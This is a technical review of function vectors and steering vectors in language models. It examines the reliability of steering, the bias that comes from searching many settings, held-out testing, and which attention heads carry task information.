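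*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* shows in Qwen 2.5 7B that a vector for the wrong task can be a much stricter control than a random one. In one test, the prompt asked for the letter after "i", and the intervention was meant to make the model give the letter before it. The vector was the difference between the model's activations for the same two operations on a number. On a scale where 1 means the model's preference shifted as much as if the prompt had asked for the preceding letter, such vectors averaged 0.55. Random vectors of equal length averaged about 0.03, but vectors for the wrong change of operation averaged 0.29.

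Nearly the whole effect looks specific to the operation when compared with random vectors, but only about half does when compared with vectors for the wrong operation. The scoring may contribute to this, because the score compares the probabilities of the new and old answers. A vector could raise it by making the old answer, "j", less likely without making the new one, "h", more likely. The study also extracts a new vector for every input, so its vectors aren't function vectors in the usual sense. Of 36 combinations of wording, domains and operations, this combination was the only one to pass both rounds of testing. The model did most of the tasks too poorly for them to qualify. In the first round, 12 combinations qualified and five passed; in the second, six qualified and three passed.

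### Inputs that move in the wrong direction

An average can hide differences between queries within one task, just as it hid differences between shifts in the month study. The best evidence for this comes from steering vectors for traits and opinions. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested these vectors on 40 multiple-choice datasets. For each question, they measured how the model's preference for the desired answer changed as they increased the vector's strength. On several datasets, this preference fell for almost half of the questions.

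Some of the variation in how well the vectors worked came from irrelevant details, such as whether the desired answer was labeled A or B. Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they extracted the vectors, so balancing them doesn't guarantee that a vector will work equally well in every case.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports the same problem for vectors from several types of prompt. Every type had a positive average effect, yet 29–43% of questions moved away from the desired answer. For example, if 60% of questions moved two points towards the desired answer and 40% moved one point away, the average would still be a gain of 0.8 points.

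Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering was more reliable on datasets where the differences between the two activations in each training pair pointed in similar directions. Low agreement between these differences is therefore a partial warning sign. However, high agreement doesn't establish which function a vector performs. The month vectors that agreed best between the two halves of the data came from the sets that failed.

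These studies measure shifts in preference between two options, so their percentages don't apply to function vectors. But the same problem can affect ordinary accuracy. If accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, the vector may have corrected 20 answers per hundred and made none wrong, or corrected 35 and made 15 wrong. With bare queries, the model gets few answers right without a vector, so adding one can make few of them wrong. With Nadaf's templates, base Llama gets 50% of past tenses right without a vector, so researchers using such prompts should report how many of those answers the vector makes wrong.

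## Choosing the heads, layer, strength and model

Before adding a function vector, a researcher has to decide how many heads to sum, which layer to use and how strong to make the vector. Todd and colleagues added the vector about a third of the way through the model, at normal strength, and summed 10 to 100 heads depending on the model's size. These simple rules may suit some models better than others. A researcher could instead try many settings and report the best one, but then part of the score will be due to luck.

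### Thirty-six models and eleven tasks

Da Silva and colleagues compared both approaches in 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, from 14 families including GPT-J, Pythia, several generations of Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. The 11 tasks are antonyms, past tense, capital cities, and translation between English and four other languages in both directions. They counted only nine tasks when estimating the computing time for function vectors, perhaps because the original collection has no Italian. They tested each function vector on 50 word pairs in zero-shot prompts and scored the model's most likely next token.

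For function vectors, they tried eight numbers of heads from 2 to 1,024, eight strengths from 0.5 to 64, and every layer. A model with 32 layers and 1,024 heads has 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 settings. Their "default" keeps the strength at 1 and tries only two numbers of heads, but it still uses the best layer, so in such a model it is the best of 2 × 32 = 64 settings. For task vectors, they varied only the layer.

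The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of five-example accuracy.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

One could cite the 76% in the second row to claim that function vectors work in most models, or the 20% in the first row to claim that they fail in most. Da Silva and colleagues emphasize the 90% threshold and conclude that neither kind of vector generalizes.

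Strictly speaking, the table supports neither statement, because it counts combinations of model and task rather than models. A figure of 52% could mean that vectors work on every task in about half of the models, or on about half of the tasks in every model. Choosing a different model could avoid the failures in the first case but not in the second. Da Silva and colleagues report large variation across both models and tasks, so the actual pattern lies between these two.

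The 50% threshold is lenient because a model can sometimes pass it without a vector. On antonyms in the tests by Hendel and colleagues, GPT-J already had a 55% share without one. The 100% threshold is harsh because sampling noise alone would put a vector exactly as good as real examples below it about half the time. After the full search, raising the threshold from 50% to 75% removes only 8% of the combinations, but raising it from 75% to 100% removes another 40%, so the choice between thresholds mostly affects vectors that work fairly well.

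The choice of tasks also matters. Eight of the 11 tasks are translation, and the four that translate from English are the ones on which function vectors did poorly in many models. These four make up 36% of the tasks. If we counted each kind of task once, treating the two directions of translation as separate kinds, translation from English would count for 20%, and the figures for function vectors would probably be higher.

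The choice of models has a similar effect. About a third of the models are versions of Llama, so the table weights that family heavily. Da Silva and colleagues tested task vectors in seven models with at least 13 billion parameters and found that they worked fairly well in all seven, so a study of large models would make task vectors look more general. Further training, such as instruction tuning, tended to help function vectors and hurt task vectors, so function vectors would compare better with task vectors in a study of only chat models than in one of only base models. Technical problems kept Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 out of the task vector tests, so the rows may not cover the same models.

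Da Silva and colleagues checked whether features of the models, such as the number of layers and heads, the vocabulary size and the type of attention, explained the differences. They found no clear pattern. For now, the only way to find out whether a function vector will work in a new model is to try it.

### The best of 2,000 settings

The full search takes the highest score on the same 50 word pairs that it reports. To see how much luck this could add, suppose that every setting has a true accuracy of 10%. A score on $n = 50$ pairs then has a standard deviation of

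$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{50}} \approx 4.2 \text{ points}$$

The highest of about 2,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. The best setting would therefore score about 24.6%, even though no setting is better than any other. This estimate is slightly low because the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, which has a longer upper tail than the normal distribution at low accuracies. The exact calculation gives 27%, or 13 to 14 correct answers out of 50.

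| Independent settings tried | Expected best score when true accuracy is 10% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 20 | 19% |
| 64 | 21% |
| 2,048 | 27% |

Trying 64 settings adds 11 points by luck, and trying 32 times as many adds only six more. The default row in the results table can therefore benefit from luck nearly as much as the full search does, so luck probably doesn't explain most of the difference between them.

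The real bias is smaller because the settings are far from independent. They all use the same word pairs, and adding a vector at layer 14 will usually give nearly the same answers as adding it at layer 15. If all 2,048 settings gave identical answers, the best score would be the score of a single setting, with no bias. If they behaved like 20 independent settings, the expected best score would be 19%. Many settings also can't produce the top score, because vectors have almost no effect in late layers or at very low strengths.

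How much luck matters depends on the threshold. If a model gets 80% right with examples, a useless vector that scores 27% by luck reaches 34% of few-shot accuracy and still fails every threshold. But if 2,048 independent settings each had a true accuracy of 60%, or 75% of few-shot accuracy, the best would score about 83%, and its vector would count as better than real examples. Luck could therefore most easily inflate the 28% in the last column of the full search.

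This bias favors the vectors, so the study is stronger evidence of their failures than of their successes. Da Silva and colleagues describe their analysis as optimistic, and even with the best of up to thousands of settings, 24% of the combinations didn't reach half of few-shot accuracy.

### Testing the chosen setting on new queries

The remedy is to choose the setting on one group of queries and report its accuracy on another. In the example above, the winning setting might score 27% on the first group, but its expected score on the second would be 10%, because the luck that raised the first score doesn't affect the second. The second score can still be too high or too low by chance, but it is no longer biased upward.

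In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, the researchers picked the best layer for each task on 50 queries and then tested it on the rest. Most of their datasets have 512 pairs, which leaves 462 for testing, and even the capitals dataset leaves 147. The larger test set also reduces sampling noise. At a true accuracy of 10%, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy falls from 4.2 points with 50 queries to 1.4 with 462.

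Testing on separate queries removes the luck involved in picking the best-scoring settings, but if a researcher tunes the settings for each task, the scores still benefit from that tuning. A good score on new queries shows that some setting works for that task, but it doesn't show that settings chosen on other tasks would work on a new one. To test whether they would, researchers could choose the layer, strength and number of heads on 10 of the 11 tasks, report accuracy on the remaining task, and repeat this with each task left out.

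I expect such a test would give results between the first two rows of the table, but none of these studies includes one. Da Silva and colleagues found that a certain range of strengths works best for most models, with moderate variation between tasks. That is encouraging, but the best layer varied widely across both models and tasks.

### When normal strength isn't enough

A failure at one strength can be hard to interpret, as Gemma 3 shows. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* built function vectors for the versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, using 16, 48 and 80 heads respectively. It searched for the best layer, but the vectors did not trigger tasks in zero-shot prompts. The same method worked in three Qwen3 models.

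The researchers suspect that the vectors were too weak. Gemma 3's residual stream grows from layer to layer, and the way the model rescales its activations may further reduce the effect of a small addition. If a vector has length 10 and the residual stream state has length 1,000, adding the vector at strength 1 changes the state by only 1% of its length. The researchers suggest that vectors in later layers may need scaling up, but leave this for future work.

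Task vectors worked in Gemma 3, so the model's activations contain information that can trigger tasks. This fits the explanation, because a task vector replaces the state with another from the same layer and so automatically has roughly the right size. Only two of 14 simple tasks, counting the colors and counting the fruits in a list, stayed below half of few-shot accuracy in all three model sizes. In Qwen3, four tasks did, including English to French and picking the first item of five. A list of tasks that "don't have task vectors" would therefore differ by model family.

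Da Silva and colleagues found that changing the strength helped in many models, which gives some support to the idea that strength matters. But function vectors did especially poorly in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, apparently even after the search over strengths, so strength may be only part of the problem in these models.

The Gemma 3 result is strong evidence that the original recipe doesn't work on that family without adjustment. Until someone repeats the test at higher strengths, it isn't strong evidence that Gemma 3 has no function vectors. This distinction matters for claims about models in general, because a model can have a working vector even if the unadjusted recipe fails on it.

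### Do a few heads serve many tasks?

A search over settings can also provide evidence about the claim that the same few heads serve many tasks. Tasks in GPT-J share a few important heads. Da Silva and colleagues found that a vector from only two of the model's 448 heads did nearly as well on the capital cities task as the best vector from any number of heads.

In Mistral 7B v0.3, however, the vector for capital cities didn't work until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Across models, translation from English also worked better with 64 or 128 heads than with 32 or fewer. Da Silva and colleagues take this as evidence against the assumption that a small group of heads holds the task information.

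That may explain the Mistral result, but the ranking could also be responsible. The average indirect effect is a mean over tasks, so heads that matter only for capitals can rank low. If Da Silva and colleagues ranked heads this way, as the original method does, they may have needed 128 heads only because the heads for capitals were far down the list. Ten heads chosen for the capitals task alone might have been enough.

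If the capitals task really needs 128 heads, its information is spread widely through the model, but if it needs ten heads that other tasks don't use, the information is concentrated and not shared. A set of 128 heads is large enough to give each of 18 tasks seven heads of its own, so a single set that works for every task can show that the tasks share heads only if the set is small.

Choosing heads separately for each task would help Mistral under the second explanation, but only the lists of heads could then show whether tasks share them. To interpret such lists, we need to know how much overlap to expect by chance. Two random sets of $k$ heads from a model with $N$ heads share, on average,

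$$\frac{k^2}{N}$$

Two randomly chosen sets of ten heads in GPT-J would share about 0.2 heads on average, so an overlap of even three or four would be striking. Two random sets of 128 heads in Mistral would share 16 on average, so an overlap of 20 would mean very little.

We also can't expect perfect overlap, because the rankings are noisy. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* ranked heads by deviation using different word pairs for the same task, and the resulting top-ten lists shared seven to ten heads. Two tasks that shared eight of their top ten heads would therefore overlap about as much as two sets of word pairs from the same task.

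The overlap also depends on the ranking method. For example, Yang and colleagues chose heads that decode to words describing the task, and most of these are not the heads with the highest average indirect effects.

Choosing the heads on one task and using their average outputs to build a vector for another would be a better test than comparing lists of heads. If heads chosen for antonyms gave a good vector for capitals, the two tasks would share a mechanism in the sense that matters for function vectors. Testing every pair of tasks this way would show whether sharing is general or limited to similar tasks, such as translation into different languages.

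### What happens when the heads are missing

Yin and Steinhardt provide the best evidence that some heads matter for many tasks, because they tested the heads on tasks they had not used to choose them. Their 12 models have between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They also examined whether function vector heads are just induction heads, which copy earlier patterns.

In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of function vector heads and the top 2% of induction heads did not overlap. In the others, the overlap was 5–15%. The two scores were still related, because function vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads, and vice versa. Disabling one kind could therefore also disable some of the other.

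Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads while leaving the top function vector heads intact, then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling only induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling only function vector heads still reduced it greatly. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so a study of small models alone could have reached a different conclusion.

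The result also depends on how researchers measure in-context learning. Earlier work on induction heads compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. By this measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models, although the difference shrank as models got larger. Both results can be right, because predicting ordinary text from a long context is different from learning a task from ten examples.

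Yin and Steinhardt tracked induction heads and function vector heads through training in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads began as induction heads and gradually changed, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

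In an appendix, Yin and Steinhardt also tested whether the heads' output is enough to trigger tasks. They built function vectors by summing the average outputs of the top 2% of heads, then added them to shuffled-label prompts on 40 tasks. The vectors restored most of the lost accuracy in every model except Pythia 2.8B. Disabling function vector heads hurt that model too, so it seems to use the heads without responding to the vectors built from them.

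Yin and Steinhardt suggest that Pythia 2.8B's heads, at 80 dimensions each, are too narrow for its size. This explanation is weak because Pythia 6.9B's vectors worked, and its heads are even narrower by the simple ratio of head dimensions to parameters. It has 128 dimensions per head but nearly two and a half times as many parameters as Pythia 2.8B. The test used a single layer, a third of the way through the model, and a single strength. Searching over layers and strengths, then testing on separate queries, might show that Pythia 2.8B only needed different settings.

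### Heads that suppress the right answer

Adding more heads doesn't always make a vector better, because some heads that respond to a task may work against it. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) looked for such heads in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt had four examples, each a pair of numbers labeled A or B by a hidden rule, such as "A if the sum is greater than 7". One family of tasks used comparisons like this one, and the other used divisibility.

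Wang first selected candidate heads, mainly those whose direct push towards the right label depended on the labels in the examples. Wang then used pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules to test whether each head moved the model towards the right answer or away from it. Wang calls the helpful heads writers and the harmful ones cancellers. Across the six combinations of model and task family, Wang found 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it had a role in both families.

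Disabling the cancellers raised accuracy on 500 new prompts in all six cases, by 2.4 to 6.8 points. In the smallest model, on the first task family, the two groups almost exactly balanced. To measure this, Wang used the difference in log probability between the right and wrong labels:

| Heads disabled | Change in favor of the right label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.6% |
| Writers | −0.25 | 49.4% |
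| Cancellers | +0.29 | 61.4% |
| Both | 0.00 | 57.6% |

A researcher who disabled all 14 heads together might conclude that they do nothing for the task on average, even though they have strong effects in opposite directions.

The accuracy gains are less convincing than they look, because the models could barely do the tasks. If Wang drew the numbers evenly and always used A for pairs that satisfied the rule, always answering B would be right 61% of the time on the first family and 71% on the second. The models scored 55–61% on the first and 55–56% on the second. Disabling cancellers might have raised accuracy partly by making the models favor the more common label. Consistent with this, replacing the writers' outputs with their averages raised accuracy on the second family by 4 to 9 points, when it should have lowered it.

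The paired prompts are better evidence. They keep the query fixed and change only the rule, so a constant preference for B can't explain why some heads push away from the answer the examples support.

The heads' roles also change between tasks. When Wang disabled the six cancellers from the first family in Pythia 410M, the score for the right answer on antonyms fell by 1.56, so these heads were helping on that task. They were still harmful on capital cities. We therefore can't infer even the direction of a head's effect on one task from its effect on another. This is a problem for any ranking that averages over tasks, because a head that helps on 17 tasks and hurts on the eighteenth can still rank near the top, and its output then goes into the vector for the task it hurts.

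Wang's candidates may differ from the heads that the original method would choose. Todd and colleagues rank heads by how much they raise the right answer's probability, which should exclude heads that mostly lower it. Methods that rank heads only by the size of their effect can include them. When Wang ranked heads by effect size, the top 20 on the first task family included nine of 14 cancellers but only one of 27 writers. On the second family, they included one of 13 cancellers and 16 of 27 writers.

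Large sets of heads chosen by the original ranking may also include harmful ones, because a set of 512 in Mistral has to include heads with little or no average benefit. Researchers could check for harmful heads by removing one head at a time from a finished vector and measuring accuracy on separate queries. If removing a head raised accuracy, the original vector would have understated what the remaining heads can do.
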